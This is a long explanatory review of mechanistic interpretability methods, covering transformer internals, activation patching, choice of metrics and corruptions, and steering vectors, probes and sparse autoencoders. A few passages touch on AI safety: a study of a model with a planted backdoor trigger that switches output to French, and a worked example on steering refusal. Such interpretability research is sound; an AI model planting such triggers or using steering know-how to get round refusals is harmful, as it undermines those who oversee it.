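# Directions, ablation and circuits: the core questions of mechanistic interpretability and how they are answered

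## The three questions and the parts of a transformer they concern

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal steps of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear functions. The constants in that chain are called weights. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the network's outputs fit the data. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), engineers specify how a network learns, but not what it learns.

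Most work in the field addresses three questions. What does a direction in the network's internal activity represent? What changes when a part is removed? Which parts carry out a given behaviour, and how are they connected? All three concern the same parts of a transformer, and researchers sometimes report an answer to one as if it settled another. Understanding why it does not requires a rough knowledge of how those parts work.

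### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Such a model takes a text and scores every possible next token. Tokens are the units of text the model processes: words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The name "Dursley", for instance, might be split into "D", "urs" and "ley".

For each token, the model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called the embedding, in a table. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at every token position. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account on the fact that, at any depth, the stream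 is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. A later part of the model can cancel an earlier addition only by adding its negative. Researchers say that a part "reads from" the stream when it takes the stream as input and "writes to" the stream when it adds its result. An activation is the set of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position, on one input.

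Layers contain two sorts of parts. An attention head moves information from one position to another. Write x_j for the stream at position j. At position i the head computes a query from x_i, and at every position j up to and including i it computes a key from x_j, each time by multiplying with a learned matrix. The better the query matches a key, the larger the weight A_ij that the head gives to position j; the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

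W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

The matrix W_V selects what information to carry over from each position, and W_O determines which directions of the residual stream it is written to. The queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, so researchers can study where a head reads separately from what it moves. A layer has several heads, which run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

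An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a non-linear function to each resulting number. The outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the stream. Each neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

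After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the stream with a token's vector is that token's score, or logit. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. The divisor is the same for all tokens, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. The logit difference between a right and a wrong next token is therefore convenient to measure.

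### A ledger of contributions

Since the final stream is a sum, a logit difference is a sum too. Let *u* be the unembedding vector of the right token minus that of the wrong one. Then

logit difference = u · embedding + Σ u · (what each head wrote) + Σ u · (what each MLP layer wrote)

However, the model normalises the stream just before the unembedding, dividing the vector by a number that reflects its overall size. That number depends on all the writes together, so the terms are not strictly independent. Elhage and colleagues note that one can merge normalisation into the neighbouring weights, but only "up to a variable scaling". If one records the scale from a particular run and holds it fixed, the split is exact for that run. Many authors skip this step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, leave normalisation out of their equations and remark that high-level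 analyses often ignore it.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". The right next token is "urs", and the wrong one here will be "avis", as in Davis. The numbers below are invented, and the stream has two entries instead of the thousands in a real model. *u* is (1, 1) with the fixed scale already included, and every part not listed writes nothing to the stream.

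| Part | Vector it writes at the last position | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 1) | +3 |
| Head B | (2, −1) | +1 |
| MLP layer | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| Total | (3, 0.5) | 3.5 |

A difference of 3.5 makes "urs" about 33 times as probable as "avis". Each row belongs to a component, a part of the network that one can intervene on separately. One can also choose finer components, such as the MLP's individual neurons. A total of −0.5 for the MLP may come from some neurons that together add 4 and others that together subtract 4.5.

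### What the ledger leaves open about head A

*What does the vector that head A writes mean?* We can learn little about this from the +3, because the ledger records only how far each write extends along *u*. A write of (0, 3) or (5, −2) would also have produced +3. In a stream with thousands of entries, the ledger leaves out nearly the whole vector, and later layers can read what it leaves out. A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and it represents the property of the text that makes an activation extend far along it. Head A's direction might represent the token "urs", surnames in general, or the fact that the text has begun to repeat itself.

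The question concerns directions because the individual entries of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, and all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to the question. One can take a part of the network and look for its role, or start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it.

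*What happens without head A?* Subtracting its contribution predicts 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, but this prediction is often poor. Ablating head A means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, then letting the rest of the model run again. This changes the values in the other rows. In the toy example, the final stream shrinks from (3, 0.5) to (1, −0.5), a little over a third of its original length. If the normalisation is recomputed, the remaining 0.5 grows to about 1.36. (Removing one head among hundreds changes the scale far less.) If the MLP layer comes after head A, it also receives a different input and writes a different output, which sometimes makes up for part of the loss.

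*Which parts feed head A, and which read from it?* The ledger cannot fully answer this question, as an example from Elhage and colleagues shows. They studied small transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. In the two-layer models they found what they named induction heads, which search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Suppose head A is one of these. At the second "D", it gives most of its attention weight to the earlier "urs" and raises the score of "urs".

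Head A can find "urs" by matching "D" because of a previous-token head in the layer before. At every position, this head writes a vector that encodes the token one step back, so the stream at "urs" carries the information that "D" came before it. Head A's key at "urs" includes this information, and its query matches it. The write that head A uses is at the first "urs" rather than at the end of the text, so it has no row in the ledger, yet the induction heads in these models depend on it entirely. A circuit is a set of such parts and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. A part can enter a circuit by feeding another head's queries, keys or values (the vectors W_V · x_j), and the previous-token head feeds head A's keys.

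Besides looking at where the heads attend, Elhage and colleagues tested this account by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The text was unlike anything in the training data, but the heads still found the earlier copies. The researchers later fixed a bug in their code that had distorted the measure of how strongly heads connect. The corrected results showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a second earlier head, which attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit was real but larger than they had first described.

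### Why one answer does not supply the others

We can know what head A's direction represents without knowing whether anything downstream uses it. Rai and colleagues make this point about the study of features in general, which reveals what information the activations hold but not how the model extracted that information or how it uses it.

An ablation doesn't show what a head's output means either. If ablating head A lowers the logit difference by 3, the head might be copying "urs", or it might be supplying a constant that later layers need on every input. An ablation also doesn't show the wiring. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head in models whose residual stream carries position information, and removing head A would hurt a model of either design. A wiring diagram can be correct and still omit what information one head passes to another. For example, "the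 previous-token head feeds head A" is compatible with several accounts of what the previous-token head writes.

This reflects a difference between observing a network and intervening on it. The ledger is an observation, an exact breakdown of what happened in one run. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations, is also an observation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next.

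The worked example is refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict well whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusal. Claims on the next rung require an intervention, in which one sets the activations to a chosen value, leaves the rest of the computation alone and compares how often the model refuses. If the rate changes, intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not follow that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new ways of getting round refusals. Questions on the top rung concern a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular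 prompt that it had complied with.

The gap between the lower two rungs shows up in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe detected a concept with high accuracy, but steering, which adds a multiple of the same direction to the activations during a run, failed to change behaviour reliably. Intervening also takes more work than probing, because it requires many runs and often human judgement of the outputs. This helps explain why people stop at the probe, even though a probe alone can't show that the direction affects behaviour.

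### Where the questions come from, and what they leave out

The vocabulary is older than its use on language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and made three claims, which they called deliberately speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions; that weights connect these features into circuits; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of features and the weights between them. One of their circuits detects cars from wheels at the bottom of an image region and car windows at the top. Rai and colleagues note that later authors also used the word for connections among whole heads and MLP layers.

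Directions need separate study largely because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so its activation alone does not show which of them is present. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, though there are now competing explanations. In InceptionV1, one layer has a neuron for cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

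Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers the following year and expected worse crowding there. They estimated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the entries of the residual stream they write to by a hundred to one. Their results covered only attention heads. They considered it a major weakness that they had made little progress on MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Attention heads are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

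Current surveys still divide the field along these lines. Zhang and colleagues group the methods for locating things inside a model under several headings. Two of these, probing and vocabulary projection (applying the unembedding to intermediate activations), are used to study what a direction represents. Causal attribution covers ablation and related methods, and circuit discovery has its own heading. The remaining two, ranking parts by magnitude and by gradient, are used mainly to choose which parts to test with methods that need more computation. Barez and colleagues likewise treat extracting features, discovering circuits and verifying them causally as distinct tasks.

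They also give whole chapters to two topics outside the three questions: how mechanisms form during training, including why some appear abruptly, and which training examples produced a given behaviour. Both concern how a network came to be, whereas directions, ablations and circuits describe the trained network. Olah and colleagues' third claim is also outside the three questions, because a complete account of head A in one model would not establish that the next model has anything like it.

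## Choosing the behaviour, the prompts and the measure

A list of contributions accounts for one prediction on one text. To learn how a model does something in general, researchers need many texts that call for the same behaviour, a second version of each text that should have a different answer, and a numerical measure of the result. They choose these before any experiment on directions, ablations or circuits, and their choices affect which components look important.

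### A behaviour the model can perform

The question of how a language model keeps track of who did what is too vague to test, but the indirect-object task is one testable piece of it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple rule gives the answer: choose the name that is not repeated. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random first names, places and objects.

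If the model can't do the task, there is no mechanism to find. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on addition as zero in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, so it would make little sense to look for an addition circuit in that model. A larger model can be a worse choice. On the *MIB* version of the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small was right 92% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 70 times its size, was right 71% of the time.

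### Prompt pairs

A prompt contains many facts. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is in English, mentions two people, and describes one of them giving something to the other. To isolate one fact, researchers pair the prompt with a counterfactual prompt that differs only in that fact, chosen so that the right answer changes. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John".

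Activation patching uses such pairs. Researchers run the model on the original prompt and store its activations (the clean run), then run it on the counterfactual prompt (the corrupted run). They then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activation replaced by the stored one (the patched run). If the output moves back towards "Mary", the component carries information about the difference between the two prompts. Researchers can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one.

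Patching usually copies an activation to the same token position in the other run, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. Replacing a one-token name with a two-token name would shift every later token by one position. Wang and colleagues therefore used only one-token names, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs of unequal length. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) can generate the swaps automatically and filter out pairs that do not line up.

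Even a one-word change can alter more than one fact. Swapping the second name changes both who the right answer is and where in the sentence that name stands. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list what different changes trace. For the prompt above, the options include these:

| Counterfactual prompt, shortened | Right answer | What differs from the original |
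|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | The right name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | The right name only |
| John and Mary … John gave | Mary | The position of the right name only |
| Alice and Bob … Carol gave | None | All the names, and no name is repeated |

Using several of these separates facts that change together in a single pair. When Wang and colleagues patched four heads with activations from prompts that changed only the position, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. The model now favoured the wrong name even though both prompts have the same right answer, so these heads must pass on information about position.

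Patching between two prompts can't reveal a component that treats both alike. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds the components that process which person is named, but misses any that only predict that a country's name comes next. They recommend small variations between prompts for exploring, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis.

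Confirmation also needs prompts that were not used in the exploration. If one picks the largest of 144 effects on a set of prompts, some of its size is probably luck. To guard against this, the researchers in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) selected layers on one set of cases, then tested them as fixed hypotheses on another. Mueller and colleagues also keep a private test set whose names and objects appear in none of the public test or training data, which checks whether a result holds for words other than those used to find it.

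### What each measure hides

Probability, though it seems the natural measure, responds unevenly to changes in the logits. If only two names are possible, a logit difference of 8 in favour of "Mary" gives it a probability of 99.97%. Halving the difference to 4 lowers the probability only to 98.2%, while halving it again to 2 lowers it to 88.1%. Components add to the logits, so a probability measure can assign different effects to components that contribute equally. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

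In a real model the rest of the vocabulary competes too. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence into their prompts, which repeated one of the two names:

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Right name repeated | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |
| Wrong name repeated once more | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |

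Repeating the right name cut the logit difference between the two names by about two thirds, but cut the right name's probability by only about a quarter. Repeating the wrong name raised the right name's probability by ten points and hardly changed the logit difference. Someone who tracked only the probability would see two shifts of similar size.

The logit difference does not change when a head raises both names equally, which is usually an advantage, since such a head does not help to choose between them. However, it can rise because "John" has become less likely rather than because "Mary" has become more likely. In the corrupted run "John" scores higher than "Mary", so a patch that damages the model and flattens its predictions will also raise the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the two answers separately.

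Accuracy records only whether the model crosses a threshold. If five heads each contribute a fifth of what is needed for the right answer, patching only one of them may leave accuracy at zero. Accuracy also has to be defined, since the 99.3% above is how often the model scores "Mary" above "John", while the 92% is how often it produces the right name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on another set of prompts.

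KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the model's probabilities over all tokens *t* with those of the clean run:

KL = Σ_t P_clean(t) · log( P_clean(t) / P(t) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows with any difference between them, so it is useful for testing whether a circuit reproduces the whole output. But GPT-2 small gives about half of its probability to tokens other than the right name, and KL divergence also includes shifts among those tokens. Its value alone therefore doesn't show whether the choice between the names changed.

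Researchers often normalise the logit difference (LD), so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the clean run scores 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0.7, recovery is 4.2 / 7 = 0.6. When the clean and corrupted scores are close together, the denominator is small and recovery becomes erratic. In one task in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), filtering out such pairs left 229 of 256.

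### Noise or a similar token

Researchers can corrupt a prompt without writing a counterfactual by adding random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the embeddings of the key tokens, typically with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to look for where a model recalls facts. It works on any text and needs no matching token. But no actual text produces such embeddings, so the model has to process inputs that never occurred in its training. Noise also doesn't supply a wrong answer for the logit difference. The strength of the noise matters too, because the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less of it, according to Heimersheim and Nanda.

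The usual advice on these choices comes from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). In their main experiment, they took 500 indirect-object prompts and corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary". They patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

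| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
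| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Head 11.10 is missing from one row because a probability cannot fall below zero. After the swap, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. The cut-off for detection was −0.027, and head 11.10 reached −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and neither harmful head could be detected from the change in probability. Both were still detected with the logit difference, which can fall below zero.

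Head 0.10 differs because Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. On clean prompts it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition. Under noise this attention largely disappears, so the head's harmful effect may come from the noise. Zhang and Nanda found similar disruption in the heads that copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts these heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.58. After a swap they behave the same way with the names exchanged, but noise splits their attention between "Mary" and "John" (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that guide this attention brought recovery to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative, but it fits their explanation that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information.

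Their second test used 145 pairs of prompts about facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. They patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported, but the swap produced hardly any peak. When they varied the number of layers patched together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap. On arithmetic prompts in another model, GPT-J, the swap gave the sharper peak for addition and subtraction, so we can't correct for noise by assuming that it always exaggerates the peak.

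The choice of token mattered at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with random names and left the second "John" alone, they identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as helpful using the logit difference. Of these, only 9.9 had appeared when they swapped the second "John". They used the same model, task and measure, but with the new prompt pairs they were tracing the identity of the names instead of which one is repeated.

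They recommend swapping tokens wherever possible, measuring the logit difference, and trying different choices of which token to corrupt. They consider KL divergence reasonable, generally advise against using probability, and recommend noise only when no suitable swap exists.

### Whether later work bears this out

Many researchers have adopted the advice. Mueller and colleagues cite it as their reason for using the logit difference, and *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) extends swapping to images by pairing pictures that differ in one property. But using the advice does not test it. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide gives much the same advice, but it is not fully independent support because it shares an author with the original.

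Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model in which the developers had planted a trigger, a sequence of nine Latin tokens that switches the output from English to French. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with either noise or the embeddings of common English words. In six of ten test cases, noise produced degenerate text such as repeated characters and fragments of code. When they restored the clean activation at the last position, recovery at layer 3 was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, however, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points, and the main conclusions about the circuit did not change.

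This supports the warning about noise, mainly for early layers and exact percentages. It doesn't suggest that every finding based on noise is wrong, and Zhang and Nanda didn't claim that. Noise can do more damage in other settings. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a particle-physics classifier, noise at every strength tested pushed the model towards one confident answer and reversed the sign of the denominator in the recovery score.

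The case against probability depends less on replication, because a probability can't fall below zero in any model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) also prefers logits, because probabilities shrink very quickly once a token is no longer among the top predictions. Some papers still use noise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), for example, uses it to corrupt a whole passage of text, for which a token-by-token swap would be hard to construct.

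### What to fix before looking at a result

A researcher who tries every combination of three measures, two corruptions and several tokens can pick the one that gives the neatest list of heads. It is better to choose one main analysis in advance and report the others as checks.

Researchers also have to choose token positions, including which token to corrupt, where to patch and where to read the output. In the earliest layers of Kulumba and colleagues' model, restoring the last position alone recovered almost nothing, while restoring all the trigger positions recovered nearly everything. Testing only the last position would have suggested that the early layers held no information about the trigger.

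Averages can hide how much results vary between prompts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated Meng and colleagues' noise experiment and found many prompts that did not show the published pattern. The uncertainty of a mean is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If recovery has a standard deviation of 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.1 with 25 prompts and about 0.02 with 500. Researchers who use noise must also choose the number of random draws per prompt. The rule for discarding pairs with small denominators is part of choosing the sample too, because it changes which pairs are included.

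A cut-off of two standard deviations compares heads with one another, so it can flag some even when none stands out. If the 144 effects followed a bell curve, six or seven would pass. One can add a minimum effect size, such as a recovery of 0.05, though any such number is partly arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues said of the 2% cut-off they used for one group of heads. A head that passes both tests on the exploratory prompts should then pass the same tests on the prompts held back.

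## Finding a candidate direction

A researcher who wants the direction that represents baseball at some layer of a model can use several methods, which can produce quite different vectors. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) sorts steering vectors into differences between activations, results of optimisation, and entries of a learned dictionary. The weights of a probe can also serve as a direction, as can the vectors of the Jacobian lens, a newer method that starts from the words the model might output.

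### Directions from labelled texts

The simplest method needs some texts about baseball and some about other things. One runs the model on all of them, records the activation h at a chosen layer and token position, and takes the difference of class means:

w = (mean of h over the baseball texts) − (mean of h over the others)

The dot product w · h measures how strongly a new activation h expresses baseball. To steer the model, one replaces h with h + αw, where the number α sets the strength.

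A logistic-regression probe uses the same data, but looks for the w and the constant b that best predict the labels. It turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and training minimises this sum over the texts, where y is 1 for baseball and 0 otherwise:

−Σ [ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

One can also use the principal component of paired differences. This means pairing up activations, scaling each difference to length one,

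δ = (h_i − h_j) / ‖h_i − h_j‖

and choosing the unit vector w for which the values w · δ vary most across the pairs. The order within each pair should be random, because the calculation starts by subtracting the average difference. If the baseball text always came first, that average would be roughly the mean difference, and the method would throw away the signal. Labels play no part in choosing w, so if the texts differ more in length than in topic, w may follow length.

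### Why a probe can disagree with the mean difference

Suppose an activation has two entries. Baseball texts average 2 higher than the other texts on the first entry and 1 higher on the second, so the mean difference is (2, 1). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so anything else that raises one entry, such as the length of the text, usually raises the other too.

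The best linear classifier for such data multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, a rule that Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, use to relate the two methods. Here that gives

(1 / 0.36) · (2 − 0.8 · 1, 1 − 0.8 · 2) = (3.33, −1.67)

which points along (2, −1). The cosine between this and the mean difference is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. With uncorrelated noise of equal size in every entry, the two directions would coincide.

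The classifier gives the second entry a negative weight even though baseball raises it. The second entry mostly measures noise that both entries share, so subtracting it removes some of that noise from the first. Along the mean difference, (2, 1), the class means are 5 apart and the standard deviation within a class is 2.86, so the classes are 1.75 standard deviations apart. Along the classifier's direction, (2, −1), the means are only 3 apart, but the standard deviation drops to 1.34, so the separation rises to 2.24 standard deviations. If both classes follow bell curves and are equally common, the classifier labels 87% of texts correctly and the mean difference labels 81%.

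For steering, however, adding (2, 1) to the average non-baseball activation gives exactly the average baseball activation. Adding (2, −1), which has the same length, gives a second entry that is 2 below that average. Because the two entries normally rise and fall together, this point is about 3.3 standard deviations from the centre of the baseball texts. Later layers will rarely have received anything like it in training.

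The probe's direction can sometimes steer better. If a later layer has learned to cancel the noise by computing twice the first entry minus the second, adding (2, −1) raises its result by 5, while adding (2, 1) raises it by only 3. We can't determine what later layers compute from one layer's activations by looking at those activations alone.

### Optimised vectors and sparse autoencoders

One way round this is to train the vector on the model's output. Given a prompt x and a suitable answer y about baseball, gradient descent looks for the w that makes the answer most probable when added to the activations:

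maximise over w: Σ_t log P( y_t | x, y_<t, with h replaced by h + w )

Such a vector aims directly at the effect, so it need not match anything the model represents when it reads about baseball.

All these methods require someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network, trained on a large number of activations from one place in the model, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is, and a decoder adds the entries up:

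z = f( h · W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z · W_dec + b_dec

The vector z has far more entries than h, from about 16,000 to a million in the SAEs of the Gemma Scope collection, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models. In that collection the function f keeps a value that reaches a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z)

Every active entry costs λ, so activating one pays only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. A larger λ means fewer active entries and a rougher copy. The hope is that a text about a baseball game in Boston will activate one entry for baseball, one for Boston and a handful of others. (A transcoder, a related network, imitates an MLP layer instead of copying an activation.)

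Each learned feature has two vectors, a column of W_enc that detects it and a row of W_dec that it adds to the copy. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use the decoder row as the feature's direction, citing a 2014 analysis of brain-imaging data by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. As in the example above, a detector's weights may only cancel noise. If the mean difference in that example had been (2, 0), the best classifier would have pointed along (1, −0.8), with a large weight on an entry that has nothing to do with baseball.

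The features start out unlabeled, so people or language models label them, usually from the texts that activate them most. The dictionary may not contain a feature for the concept one wants.

### How the methods compare

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It used 500 concepts, drawn from the labels of existing SAE features, for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed the concept, and detection was tested on new texts. Some of the new texts were hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

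Wu and colleagues scored detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it brought in the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. They chose the steering strength using half the instructions and scored the answers to the other half.

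| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Vector optimised on the output | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
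| Word counts, without looking inside the model | 0.914 | – |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but steered less than half as well. Noise cancellation would produce this gap, though the scores alone don't establish the cause. Using the training texts to choose SAE features brought their detection scores close to those of the best methods but didn't change how well they steered. A direction's detection score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will steer.

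The detection scores are also somewhat suspect. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so wording alone is enough for a high score. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones, so a method could score well partly by distinguishing the two models' writing.

The low score of the optimised vector is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, scored best among the vector methods, and it is also trained on the model's output. But it scales the added vector by how strongly the text already expresses the concept, so the same vector must both detect the concept and steer the model.

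SAEs might still help where labelled data are poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

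To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, they picked the method with the best validation score on each task and then measured its test score. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods raised that score. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes were picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no advantage when the training set was cut to as few as two examples or when one class was made rare.

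Validation scores are unreliable when data is mislabelled or when texts are unlike the training texts, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in these two cases. The SAE probe did worse on average in both. One reason is that an SAE probe can include irrelevant features. The probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which was labelled as concerning materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised that probe's AUC on the altered texts by 0.024.

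These results are evidence against using SAEs to find a concept that one can already name and label, but they are less informative about using SAEs to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

Jørgensen and Hansen have since made the clearest challenge to the ranking. They suspected that poor labels had lowered the SAEs' scores, so they matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, based on how well a feature's activity predicted a tag. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. On the *AxBench* scoring, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original study on several forums, but prompting still did better.

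The comparison is uneven. The new concepts were simple topics for which the dictionary had a good match, and prompting also scored higher on them than before. The figures for LoRA and the mean difference came from Wu and colleagues' concepts and layers. So Jørgensen and Hansen show that a well-chosen SAE feature can steer far better than 0.165 suggests, but not that it beats a mean difference computed for the same concept.

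### Which layer, and which token

Attention heads never read from later positions, so the activation at "bar" in "The bar is made of metal" can't reflect which kind of bar the writer means. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained their main probes on the last token, whose activation can draw on the whole text. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because their plain classifiers did best there. *AxBench* uses every token instead, labelling each one in a baseball text as baseball, even "the", and combining the token scores afterwards. This catches a concept wherever it comes up, but it mislabels many tokens.

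The best layer for detection may not be the best for steering. In the 9-billion-parameter model, moving the mean difference from layer 20 to layer 31 lowered the detection score only from 0.955 to 0.921, but roughly halved the steering score, from 0.322 to 0.158. In the smaller model, the steering score fell similarly between layers 10 and 20, while detection barely changed.

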